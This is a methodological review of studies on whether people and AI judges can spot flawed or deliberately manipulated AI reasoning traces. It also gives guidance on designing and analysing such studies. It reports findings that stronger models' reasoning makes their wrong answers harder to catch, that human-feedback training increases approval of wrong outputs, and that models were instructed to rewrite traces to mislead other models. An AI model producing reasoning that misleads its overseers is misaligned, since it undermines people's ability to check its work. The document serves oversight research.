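The 55% accuracy in the table partly results from how the researchers chose the problems. They picked ten problems for each of the four groups using verdicts that AI judges gave immediately, from the answer alone. This guarantees that judges working the same way will score near 50%. It also exaggerates how much the reasoning helped the judges, because they had so many errors to correct.

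For the rest of the paper, Zhu and colleagues used judges that thought before judging when shown only the answer, and judges that judged immediately when shown the reasoning. Their accuracies were nearly the same (85.0% and 84.8%), much like the students' results. But this compares a judge that has worked on the problem with one that hasn't. When the judges thought first in both conditions, seeing the reasoning raised their accuracy by about 6 points, while the students' accuracy fell by nearly 3. The students' fall amounts to four judgments out of 152, so it could easily be chance.

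### Do better models write reasoning that is harder to check?

The main finding of Zhu and colleagues is that more accurate models often give reasoning that makes their wrong answers harder to spot. These are their results on primary-school maths problems:

| Model | Accuracy | Balanced verifiability | Wrong answers caught, if accepted without reasoning | Wrong answers caught, if rejected without reasoning |
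|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 75.4% | 0.760 | 46.9% | 72.3% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 77.9% | 0.804 | 59.5% | 76.4% |
| Tulu3.1-8B | 88.2% | 0.788 | 50.6% | 76.8% |
| Grok-4 | 92.7% | 0.627 | 7.1% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95.9% | 0.569 | 7.3% | 26.3% |
| Llama4-Maverick | 97.2% | 0.640 | 22.3% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3 | 97.8% | 0.653 | 15.7% | 35.5% |

The last column is the most worrying because the judges had rejected these wrong answers when they saw only the answers, but accepted at least half of them after reading a stronger model's reasoning.

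Zhu and colleagues say the pattern holds on all five benchmarks, but their tables contain exceptions. On competition maths, Llama4-Maverick was right 90.3% of the time and had the highest verifiability of all seven models (0.833). On a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Qwen3 had the highest verifiability, although it was more accurate than any of the three weakest models.

Question difficulty might also explain much of the pattern. A model that gets 98% of school maths right fails only on the most difficult or ambiguous questions, where small judges are likely to struggle too. Sorting the answers by the judge's first verdict only partly controls for difficulty, because a judge can reject a wrong answer by luck. Half of Qwen3's score also depends on very few wrong answers, equivalent to about four of the 200 questions.

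Nobody has tested whether people would rank the models in this order, and Zhu and colleagues didn't use the students' results to compare models. The finding is consistent with the experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which people approved more wrong outputs after a model had trained on human feedback. When Zhu and colleagues followed one small model through its training, their AI judges caught fewer of its wrong answers to school maths problems after the stage that teaches a model which responses people prefer. For answers that had already fooled the judges, the detection rate fell from 71.7% to 60.2%.

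The evidence for the paper's remedies also comes from AI judges. Rewriting the reasoning to point out where it conflicted with the model's other attempts raised verifiability by 0.02 to 0.08 on maths. Inserting a stronger model's notes beside false claims raised it by 0.03 to 0.09 on factual questions. Setting the reasoning out in numbered steps lowered it slightly on school maths. No people read the rewritten versions. Zhou and colleagues found that some kinds of structure did help students, but those were interactive displays, which a judge reading plain text would not see.

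### AI judges on the planted errors

Park and colleagues gave AI models the same moral scenarios and faulty traces that they gave their human readers. Six models caught 30–68% of omissions, 70–94% of contradictions and 50–88% of invented details. People caught 39.4%, 69.0% and 66.3% respectively, which is within or just below the models' ranges, and both groups caught omissions least often. These similar rates alone don't show that the models can stand in for human raters.

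But the resemblance depends on the prompt. Park and colleagues tried the general question that people answered, a version with definitions of the error types, and a version that also told the judge to look for a missing premise. The d′ values below are calculated from their percentages.

| Prompt | Clean traces flagged | Omissions flagged | Contradictions flagged | d′, omissions | d′, contradictions |
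|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General question | 20% | 31% | 75% | 0.35 | 1.52 |
| With definitions | 20% | 79% | 98% | 1.65 | 2.90 |
| Told to look for a missing premise | 50% | 90% | 82% | 1.28 | 0.92 |

When asked the general question, the judge distinguished contradictions from clean traces as well as people did (1.52 against 1.51), but was only about half as sensitive to omissions (0.35 against 0.75). When given definitions, it was much better than people at both. A few lines of the prompt could therefore determine whether a researcher finds AI judges worse than people at noticing omissions or far better.

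Adding definitions improved the judge's sensitivity, but telling it to look for missing premises mostly made it flag traces more readily. With that instruction, it caught 90% of omissions but also flagged half of the clean traces, and its sensitivity fell. The 79% may also overstate the judge's performance, because Park and colleagues kept an altered trace only if an AI judge confirmed that it contained the intended error.

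Running one AI judge many times doesn't replace a group of human readers, because every run may overlook a gap that some of the people would notice. Park and colleagues asked a model about each trace five times. It identified omissions in 28.4% of attempts, but it missed 58% of the omissions all five times. If each attempt had independently had a 28.4% chance of success, it would have missed only about 19% all five times. Park and colleagues describe the model's detection of omissions as unstable, but these figures suggest that it mostly missed the same ones each time.

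### Right answers with bad working

AI judges differ from people more systematically when a solution reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning. The triangle trace, for example, halves 5 × 12 and calls the result the perimeter. A judge that solves the problem itself and gets the same answer, 30, may not check the steps closely.

In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,001 maths solutions that had correct answers but flawed reasoning. To create the flaws, they removed a fact from the problem, shuffled the steps, deleted an essential step or had a model write a circular argument. Nine leading models and 195 people graded solutions from 0 to 3, and any grade below 3 counted as noticing a flaw. Both groups also solved problems themselves and graded two kinds of ordinary solution for comparison.

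| Task | People | Nine AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Solving problems | 80.8% | 94.7% or more |
| Accepting sound solutions | 83.1% | 90.5–96.6% |
| Rejecting flawed solutions with wrong answers | 80.3% | 97.4% or more |
| Rejecting flawed solutions with right answers | 74.5% | 25.2–83.4% |

People were about 6 percentage points worse at grading the last kind of solution than at solving problems. The gap was much larger for most of the models. GPT-5 caught 51.6% of the flawed solutions and gave full marks to the rest. The older o1 caught only 25.2%. Claude Fable 5 did best, at 83.4%, which was better than people did.

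Sun and colleagues conclude that people are better than most of these models at evaluating reasoning. But people saw only primary-school maths problems, while the models also graded solutions to harder competition problems, and did worse on them. A large gap between solving and evaluating accuracy can also simply reflect excellent solving. Claude Fable 5 has a larger gap than people do, although it was more accurate than they were at both.

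People may also have caught more flaws than GPT-5 partly because they were more willing to object. They marked down 16.9% of the sound solutions, while none of the models marked down more than 9.5%. These rates give people a d′ of about 1.6 and GPT-5 a d′ between 1.4 and 1.9, so GPT-5 may have been just as able to tell flawed reasoning from sound reasoning, but more lenient.

It's debatable whether some of these solutions deserved to lose marks. In one problem, Henry cycles 60 miles, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. In the flawed solution, he has 40 miles left after the first stop, so he rode 25 miles between the two. DeepSeek R1 detected that the step subtracting 15 was missing, but gave full marks on the assumption that the student had done it mentally. Plenty of teachers would do the same. People were also close to chance at catching deleted steps, and none of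 the grading examples that they and the models saw included one.

Sun and colleagues tested whether the right answer was influencing the verdict. They took flawed solutions that four open models had accepted and replaced the models' internal activity at the final answer with the activity that a wrong answer produced. Between 52% and 86% of the verdicts changed to "incorrect", so the answer strongly affects the verdict. But this doesn't show that the right answer had stopped the models from detecting the bad step, because a wrong answer is itself a valid reason to reject a solution. In one of the paper's examples, the only error the model reported after the change was the wrong final answer.

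By these figures, AI judges used in place of people would overestimate how often people reject wrong answers, and most would underestimate how often people object to bad reasoning behind a right one. Because these errors run in opposite directions, no single correction factor could fix both.

### Which human judgments AI can approximate

AI judges agree most closely with people when they only have to check whether a text contains something specified in advance. In *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning faithfulness, raters decided whether a model's output explicitly identified a flaw in reasoning it had been shown. The AI judge agreed with people as well as people agreed with each other, with a kappa of 0.70 in both cases. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable AI behaviour, raters checked each response for one specific fault. Kappa was 0.71 between the judge and people, and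 0.76 between people.

Those human–human figures, which Zhu and colleagues' study lacks, are essential for interpreting the human–AI ones. Researchers also need to check each new task separately. Young's two scoring methods disagreed widely even on whether a trace acknowledges a hint, which seems simple to judge.

Agreement among several AI judges can't replace this check. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a study of European human-rights cases, three AI judges agreed with one another far more than three human annotators did, scoring 0.41 on a scale similar to kappa, compared with 0.09 to 0.14 for the people. But the AI judges' scores didn't match the people's average scores well. When experts disagree, the result also depends on which human standard researchers choose. The healthcare review describes an AI judge that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time,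 but with the majority of experts only 51%.

An AI judge could therefore do much of the labelling in a study of human readers, such as confirming that a planted error is present or sorting participants' comments. There is much less reason to trust it to predict whether readers will notice the error unprompted, which depends on how much maths they know, how long they spend and whether they already like the conclusion. GPT-5, for example, would be too capable to represent readers who can't solve the problem, and a weaker judge wouldn't necessarily make the same mistakes as those readers.

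These studies offer even less evidence on whether AI judges can stand in for people when measuring trust, confidence or the effects of layout. Zhu and colleagues asked their students how confident they were and how helpful they found the reasoning, but compared the AI judges with them only on whether the answer was correct. A model can produce a trust rating from 1 to 7 if asked, but none of these experiments shows that the rating would match what people report or predict whether they would act on the answer.

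## How to design a study of this kind

Most studies of readers have measured things like how many planted errors people catch or how much they trust a reasoning trace. To test directly whether people can tell manipulated traces from benign ones, a team has to choose the traces, the readers, the questions and the number of judgments. A serious mistake in any one of these choices can make the results useless.

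### Where the traces come from

Planting an error in a sound trace gives researchers the most control. They know where the error is, so they can ask readers to find it, and they can use the original trace for comparison. But this measures the hit rate for only one kind of error in one kind of text. That rate may not apply to the mistakes models make on their own, which can be subtler and can occur several times in one trace.

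A model's own mistakes, like the wrong answers from DeepSeek R1 that Palod and colleagues used, are closer to what users see. But someone has to find and label them, and experts may disagree about which step went wrong. Models also tend to fail on harder problems, so readers might do badly on these traces because of the problem's difficulty rather than the reasoning. To control for difficulty, the team could have the model attempt each problem many times, then use one right and one wrong attempt at the same problem. To make labeling easier, the team could use computer-generated problems like those of Puduppully and colleagues, where a program can check every step, though such problems are artificial.

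To conclude anything about deception, a study needs traces written to mislead. It also needs benign traces that contain the model's own mistakes, because otherwise readers who are only good at spotting errors will seem good at spotting manipulation. Even then, the findings apply only to text written on instruction to mislead, since a model that misled people without being told to might write differently.

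### Flawed reasoning with right answers

If every flawed trace ends in a wrong answer, readers can score well by solving the problem themselves and ignoring the reasoning. The team can prevent this by including flawed traces that reach the right answer. The triangle problem, whose correct answer is 30 cm, shows the possible combinations:

| Trace | Ends in 30 cm | Ends in a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
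| Sound | Finds 13 and adds the sides | Doesn't occur |
| Flawed by the model's own mistake | Halves 5 × 12, which gives the area | Adds only the two legs and gets 17 |
| Flawed on purpose | Someone deletes the line that finds 13 | Someone changes 13 to 14, which leads to 31 |

All the answers in the middle column are right, so readers who can tell sound traces from flawed ones there must be using the reasoning. Comparing the two flawed rows shows whether readers can recognise manipulation as well as error. Models do sometimes give right answers with flawed reasoning. On the hardest problems that Puduppully and colleagues tried, nearly a third of their small model's right answers came with invalid working.

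Moral questions have no provably right answer, but the same precaution applies. Park and colleagues used some traces whose verdicts matched the benchmark's and others whose verdicts contradicted it. Readers flagged far more clean traces in the second group, so using only one group would have produced a very different false-alarm rate.

### Matching the traces and checking the edits

Readers shouldn't be able to pick out the manipulated traces by their length or style. The simplest precaution is to have the same model write both kinds. Aggarwal, Mishra and Awekar did this in *Evaluating Inter-Model Reasoning Transfer* (2026, first released that February as *Reusability and Verifiability*), a study of whether one AI model's reasoning can mislead another. Four models each solved a set of problems and then rewrote their own traces to include one fatal error, with instructions to keep the length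 and tone. Seven other models were then given those traces and answered the same problems.

Two people and an AI judge checked 1,000 of the rewritten traces for coherence. A trace failed only if it was unreadable, gibberish or unrelated to the question, so one with wrong numbers and bad logic could still pass. All three agreed on 925 traces, and they judged 227 of those (24.5%) incoherent. Incoherent traces might mislead a model by confusing it rather than persuading it. The published scores for how often each model was misled don't separate confusion from persuasion.

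With human readers, incoherent traces would probably cause the opposite problem, because gibberish is easy to spot. Suppose readers flag 20% of benign traces and 20% of coherent misleading ones, so they can't tell them apart, but also flag every incoherent trace. If 24.5% of the manipulated traces are incoherent, the overall hit rate is

0.245 × 100% + 0.755 × 20% ≈ 40%

A hit rate of about 40% and a false-alarm rate of 20% give a d′ (the measure of how well readers tell misleading reasoning from honest reasoning) of about 0.6. The study would then report that readers have a modest ability to detect misleading reasoning, even though they have no such ability.

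A coherence check isn't enough either, because a correct trace that was never manipulated will pass it. DeepSeek-R1 often refused to corrupt its own trace and returned a correct one. On primary-school maths, R1's supposedly corrupted traces overturned only 15% of the other models' right answers, compared with 77% for Phi4-Reasoning's. Aggarwal and colleagues attribute R1's low figure to these refusals. A team that missed them would conclude that readers are good at resisting R1's misleading arguments.

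Park and colleagues used a better set of checks. Two annotators read 120 of the altered traces. They found the intended error in 95.8% of them and an unintended one in 3.3%, and judged 97.5% still coherent. Failures at this rate have little effect on the results. If 4.2% of the traces with omissions were actually clean, and readers flagged those as often as other clean traces, the hit rate for real omissions would be 40.4% instead of the reported 39.4%.

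They also ran ROSCOE, an automatic tool for scoring reasoning, to compare altered traces with their originals. Deleting a step worsened the score for missing steps by 2.38 standard deviations and left the score for self-consistency almost unchanged. Adding a contradiction worsened self-consistency by 1.04 standard deviations, but also worsened the missing-steps score by 1.24. According to the paper's caption, each kind of edit left the other score essentially unchanged, but this is true only of deletions. Readers may therefore have caught contradictions more often partly because those edits also disrupted the argument in other ways.

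Some edits unavoidably create differences between manipulated and benign traces. Park and colleagues confirmed that changing a trace's tone altered its length by only 1.5 tokens on average, but deleting a sentence always shortens the trace. A team could offset this by cutting an unimportant sentence from each benign trace. More generally, researchers should put the benign traces through the same rewriting process as the manipulated ones, so that awkward joins appear in both.

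Selection can also make the set unrepresentative. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* kept only problems that had the same right answer in all six layouts, which left 27 of 140 candidates. A filter like this tends to keep easy problems. Screening edits with an AI judge, as Park and colleagues did, has a similar effect because it removes errors too subtle for the judge to detect.

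### Choosing the readers

The most important fact about a reader is probably whether they could solve the problem alone. Readers who can will often catch a false step by comparing it with their own working, while the others have to rely on the text. Both groups are worth studying, but an average across both may not describe either group well.

The best way to find out how well participants can solve the problems themselves is to give them a short placement test on similar problems before they see a trace. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 recommendations for experiments on how AI affects people, advises measuring both subject knowledge and familiarity with AI before assigning people to groups. For studies with fewer than 500 people, it recommends dividing participants by these measures and randomising within each division, so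 that one group doesn't end up with most of the experts.

Asking people whether they could solve a problem is quicker than testing them, but less reliable. Palod and colleagues required anyone who claimed to know the answer to write it down before seeing the AI's. This catches people who overrate themselves, but not those who underrate themselves.

Paying readers for accuracy gives them a reason to check the reasoning. Palod and colleagues offered up to $2 for correct judgments on top of a $3 base. The payment scheme also affects how readily readers flag a trace. If they lose money for missing a manipulated trace but not for flagging an honest one, they will flag more traces of both kinds. Groups being compared should therefore have the same payment scheme.

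A tight time limit can make a study measure reading speed instead of judgment. Wen and colleagues gave people three minutes for passages that would take most readers much longer. A pilot can show how long a careful reader needs, and the team can then set a longer limit, or set none and record how long people take. A short limit is reasonable if the team wants to know how people behave in a hurry, but the team should mention the limit in its conclusion.

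Readers who are warned that half the traces are manipulated will look harder than someone using a chatbot, and will probably object more readily too. A study without a warning is closer to everyday use, but only for the first judgment, because the question itself tells readers what to look for. Park and colleagues avoided this by showing each person a single trace, which meant recruiting 800 people. The team could also warn a random half of its readers. If warned readers flag more benign traces as well as more manipulated ones, the warning may have changed only how readily they object.

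Outside help may be the hardest thing to control. Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* described checking steps in a browser, which is sensible and something real users can do too. But an online participant can also paste the whole trace into a chatbot, and then the study partly measures the chatbot's ability. Palod and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't rule out outside tools. *Principles and Guidelines* suggests tracking tool use with activity logs, screen recordings or browser extensions. Supervised in-person testing costs more but is more secure. If the team allows outside tools, it should record who used them.

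### What to ask

A yes/no question about each trace ("Did someone alter this reasoning to mislead you?") resembles the decision users face and produces the hit and false-alarm rates needed for d′. A scale from "certainly not" to "certainly" takes hardly any longer to answer and lets researchers calculate both rates at several cut-offs. They can then check the assumption behind d′ that suspicion varies as much for honest traces as for manipulated ones.

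Alternatively, readers can see two traces and choose the manipulated one. This largely removes differences in how readily people flag a trace, because everyone has to pick exactly one. The scores can't be compared directly with yes/no accuracy, because a reader with a d′ of 0.38 and no bias toward either answer would get 57.5% of yes/no judgments right but choose correctly in about 61% of pairs. The two traces should also deal with different problems. If one gives the triangle's third side as 13 and the other as 14, readers only have to notice the difference and work out which number is right.

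Neither format shows whether readers can tell manipulation from ordinary error unless the team asks them to. The team could offer three answers: the reasoning is sound, it contains an honest mistake, or someone deliberately made it misleading. Readers who can spot flaws but not intent would then choose "mistake" and "misleading" in the same proportions for both kinds of flawed trace.

Asking readers to point to the faulty step shows whether they objected for the right reason. The team should decide in advance which steps count as correct answers, since one error can show up in several places, and should try the traces on a few experts first. It also needs to report the score readers would get by guessing, which is 20% if one step out of five counts as correct.

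A study should ask about trust and errors in separate questions, preferably put to different readers. Park and colleagues asked about errors first, which may have lowered the trust ratings. Randomising the order would let researchers measure that effect, and asking each reader only one of the questions would avoid it.

The wording of the instructions can change the task. Aggarwal and colleagues told their models to answer "using the logic provided". A model that noticed the error in that logic could still have followed the instruction and given the wrong answer. If researchers gave people the same instruction, they would learn whether people could follow an argument but not whether people believed it.

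### Comparison groups and a plan made in advance

A study needs benign traces to measure the false-alarm rate. It is also useful to include a group that sees only the problem and the answer. If that group judges the answers as accurately as the group that reads the reasoning, the traces haven't helped. Both groups should see answers from the same model, unlike the groups in the main comparison by Fernandes and colleagues. *Principles and Guidelines* adds that the screens should look alike apart from the feature being tested, because otherwise something like an extra button could account for the difference between groups.

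Before collecting any data, the team should publish its main measure, its planned number of readers, its rules for excluding people and its analysis. This is called preregistration. It matters because a study like this produces many possible results. With a dozen independent comparisons and no real differences, the chance that at least one will fall below the usual threshold of p < .05 is

1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%

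*Principles and Guidelines* recommends choosing a single main outcome and requiring p < .005 for new claims, which would reduce that chance to about 6%. The stricter threshold requires a larger study, and according to the framework, nobody has yet tested whether following its guidelines improves research. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting AI evaluations, sets no threshold but asks researchers to say which analyses they planned beforehand, how they decided when to stop collecting data, and how they dealt with judgments that weren't independent.

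Judgments usually aren't independent. Ten answers from one suspicious person tell researchers less than ten answers from ten people, and one badly edited trace can catch out everybody who reads it. A statistical model can account for both by treating the readers and the traces as random samples from larger populations. These are called random effects. One suitable model is

z(chance that reader i flags trace j) = a + d·Mⱼ + uᵢ + vᵢ·Mⱼ + wⱼ

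Mⱼ is 1 if trace j is manipulated and 0 if it is benign. The term uᵢ is how readily reader i objects compared with other readers, vᵢ is how much better or worse that reader is at telling manipulated traces from benign ones, and wⱼ is how suspicious trace j looks compared with others of its kind. Without these three terms, a is the z value of the false-alarm rate and d is d′. Including them lets the model estimate the sensitivity of a typical reader and gives a more realistic margin of error.

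Park and colleagues included a random effect for each scenario. They didn't need one for readers, since each reader made only one judgment.

### A worked example

Suppose the team prepares 120 problems, each with one benign and one manipulated trace. Twenty-four people judge ten traces each, five of each kind, and nobody sees both versions of a problem. Every trace gets one judgment. These are the invented results:

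| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 120 manipulated traces | 66 | 54 |
| 120 benign traces | 48 | 72 |

The hit rate is 55% and the false-alarm rate is 40%. Readers were right 138 times out of 240 (66 + 72), or 57.5% of the time. If the judgments are independent, the 95% interval for that accuracy is

0.575 ± 1.96 × √(0.575 × 0.425 / 240) = 0.575 ± 0.063

or roughly 51% to 64%. Sensitivity is

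d′ = z(0.55) − z(0.40) ≈ 0.13 + 0.25 = 0.38

with an interval from about 0.06 to 0.70. The readers seem to have some ability to spot manipulation, but not much.

Each person made ten judgments, though, and those are probably related. Statisticians measure this with the within-rater correlation, ρ, which is zero if knowing that a reader got one trace right says nothing about how they did on the others. When each reader makes m judgments, the number needed for a given precision rises by a factor called the design effect:

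design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

For ten judgments and a correlation of 0.05, this is 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45. The 240 judgments then carry about as much information as 166 independent ones, and the interval widens to between 50% and 65%, so a result that looked clear becomes borderline.

The study would be much weaker if all 24 people had read the same ten traces. Suppose judgments of the same trace have a correlation of 0.1. With 24 judgments per trace, this correlation adds 23 × 0.1 = 2.3 to the design effect, bringing it to 3.75. The study would then have the precision of 64 independent judgments, with an interval from 45% to 70%. Recruiting more readers would help only up to a point, because there would still be only five manipulated traces.

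Suppose the team had collected just 40 judgments and again found an accuracy of 57.5% (23 right). Even if the judgments are independent, the interval runs from about 42% to 73%. That range includes both 50%, which would mean the readers have no skill, and 70%, which would mean a d′ of about 1. The team could accurately report "no significant difference from chance", but couldn't conclude that people cannot detect manipulated reasoning.

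### Showing that an effect is too small to matter

A team that suspects people can't recognise manipulation can use equivalence testing to support that conclusion. No study can show that an ability is exactly zero, but an equivalence test can show that any ability is too small to matter. The usual method is called two one-sided tests. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) introduced it to many psychologists, and *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains it for biologists.

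The researchers first choose the smallest effect they would care about. Suppose they decide that accuracy between 45% and 55% is practically the same as guessing. They then test two claims, that true accuracy is at least 55% and that it is at most 45%. If they can reject both at the .05 level, they can conclude that accuracy is within those bounds. This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between 45% and 55%. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% error on one side.

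The table applies this to four possible results, treating all judgments as independent:

| Judgments | Accuracy | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50% | 35–65% | 37–63% | Inconclusive |
| 240 | 57.5% | 51–64% | 52–63% | Some skill, perhaps too little to matter |
| 1,000 | 51% | 48–54% | 48–54% | No skill large enough to matter |
| 4,000 | 52% | 50.5–53.5% | 51–53% | Some skill, but too little to matter |

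The 40 readers' judgments support the weakest conclusion, even though their accuracy of exactly 50% looks most like guessing. In the last row, readers' accuracy differs from chance, but by less than the team considers important. Tomek and colleagues use a similar example to show that a result can be statistically significant but too small to matter in practice.

The result of an equivalence test depends on its bounds, and no universal rule exists for choosing them. Tomek and colleagues suggest asking what size of result would change someone's practice. A company that plans to have staff review traces might need far more than 55% accuracy to justify the cost, so it could reasonably set wider bounds. Researchers should fix the bounds before seeing the data, because almost any result can look like equivalence if the bounds are wide enough.

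The method also applies to claims that people trust misleading and honest reasoning equally. Suppose 12 people rate both kinds on a 7-point scale, and the difference between each person's two ratings averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1.5. The 90% interval is about ±0.8 points, so if the researchers consider half a point important, they can't rule out a difference of that size. Even if there were truly no difference, they would need nearly 80 people for an 80% chance of ruling out a half-point difference.

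### How many judgments

The number of judgments depends on the smallest effect that the team wants to detect. Suppose it wants an 80% chance of getting a significant result (80% power) if true accuracy is 60% and chance is 50%. With the usual .05 threshold, the number of independent judgments is

n = [1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)]² / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 194

The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With ten judgments per person and a within-rater correlation of 0.05, the design effect of 1.45 raises this to about 282, or 29 people. The same calculation for other aims gives:

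| Aim | Independent judgments | Ten per person, correlation 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Detect 60% against 50% | 194 | 282 |
| Detect 60% against 50%, at p < .005 | 330 | 479 |
| Detect 55% against 50% | 783 | 1,135 |
| Show that accuracy is between 45% and 55%, if it is really 50% | 857 | 1,242 |
| Detect 60% in one group against 50% in another | 388 per group | 562 per group |

Detecting an effect half as large takes roughly four times as many judgments. Comparing two groups also takes about four times as many judgments in total as comparing one group with chance, because both groups' results are uncertain. Palod and colleagues had 200 judgments per group, about half the number needed in the last row, even if all judgments are independent.

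Testing whether a trace helps novices more than experts takes an even larger sample, which *Principles and Guidelines* estimates at about four times the sample needed for the main effect. The size of an effect in one earlier study is also an unreliable basis for planning. The same paper cites evidence that effects in the social and behavioural sciences are typically less than half as large when researchers repeat the studies.

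These calculations assume that each trace is new or that traces vary little. If many people read the same few traces, the team also needs to account for that, preferably by simulating the whole study with plausible differences between readers and between traces.

### When manipulation is rare

Half the traces in the worked example were manipulated. In ordinary use the share might be far lower, and that changes what a flag means. Suppose 1% of traces are manipulated and readers keep the same hit and false-alarm rates. Out of 10,000 traces:

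| | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulated | 100 | 55 |
| Benign | 9,900 | 3,960 |

Only 55 of the 4,015 flags would be right, or about 1.4%, compared with 66 of 114, or 58%, in the study itself. The share falls because there are now 99 benign traces for every manipulated one, not because the readers are any worse at telling them apart.

An unflagged trace isn't much safer than average either. Of the 5,985 unflagged traces, 45 would be manipulated, which is 0.75%, compared with 1% of all traces. Even with excellent readers, who catch 90% of manipulated traces and wrongly flag 5% of honest ones, only about 15% of flagged traces would be manipulated.

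Readers can still be useful if a flag only prompts a second check. A low success rate may then be acceptable, depending on how long each check takes. But a study that reports only the share of correct flags in a balanced set is very misleading about how a warning would work in practice. Readers who rarely see a manipulated trace may also become less willing to flag one, so the 55% and 40% figures might change.

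### A checklist for reading a published study

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, asks researchers who compare models with people to state how many people took part, how they recruited them and what qualifications they had. The same details belong in any study of people reading AI reasoning. A reader can then ask:

- Did people judge what the conclusion is about (the answer, the validity of the steps, an intent to mislead, or which steps mattered)?
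- Did they read raw traces, summaries or explanations written afterwards?
- Did anyone check that the altered traces were coherent and contained the intended flaw and no others?
- Did some flawed traces reach the right answer, and did some benign ones contain mistakes?
- Does the paper report false alarms as well as hits?
- Could the participants have solved the problems themselves, and did they know what to look for?
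- How many people and how many different traces does each percentage rest on?
- If the paper reports no difference, how large a difference could it have missed?
- Did the researchers choose their main measure before seeing the results?
- How common were manipulated traces or wrong answers in the study, compared with ordinary use?
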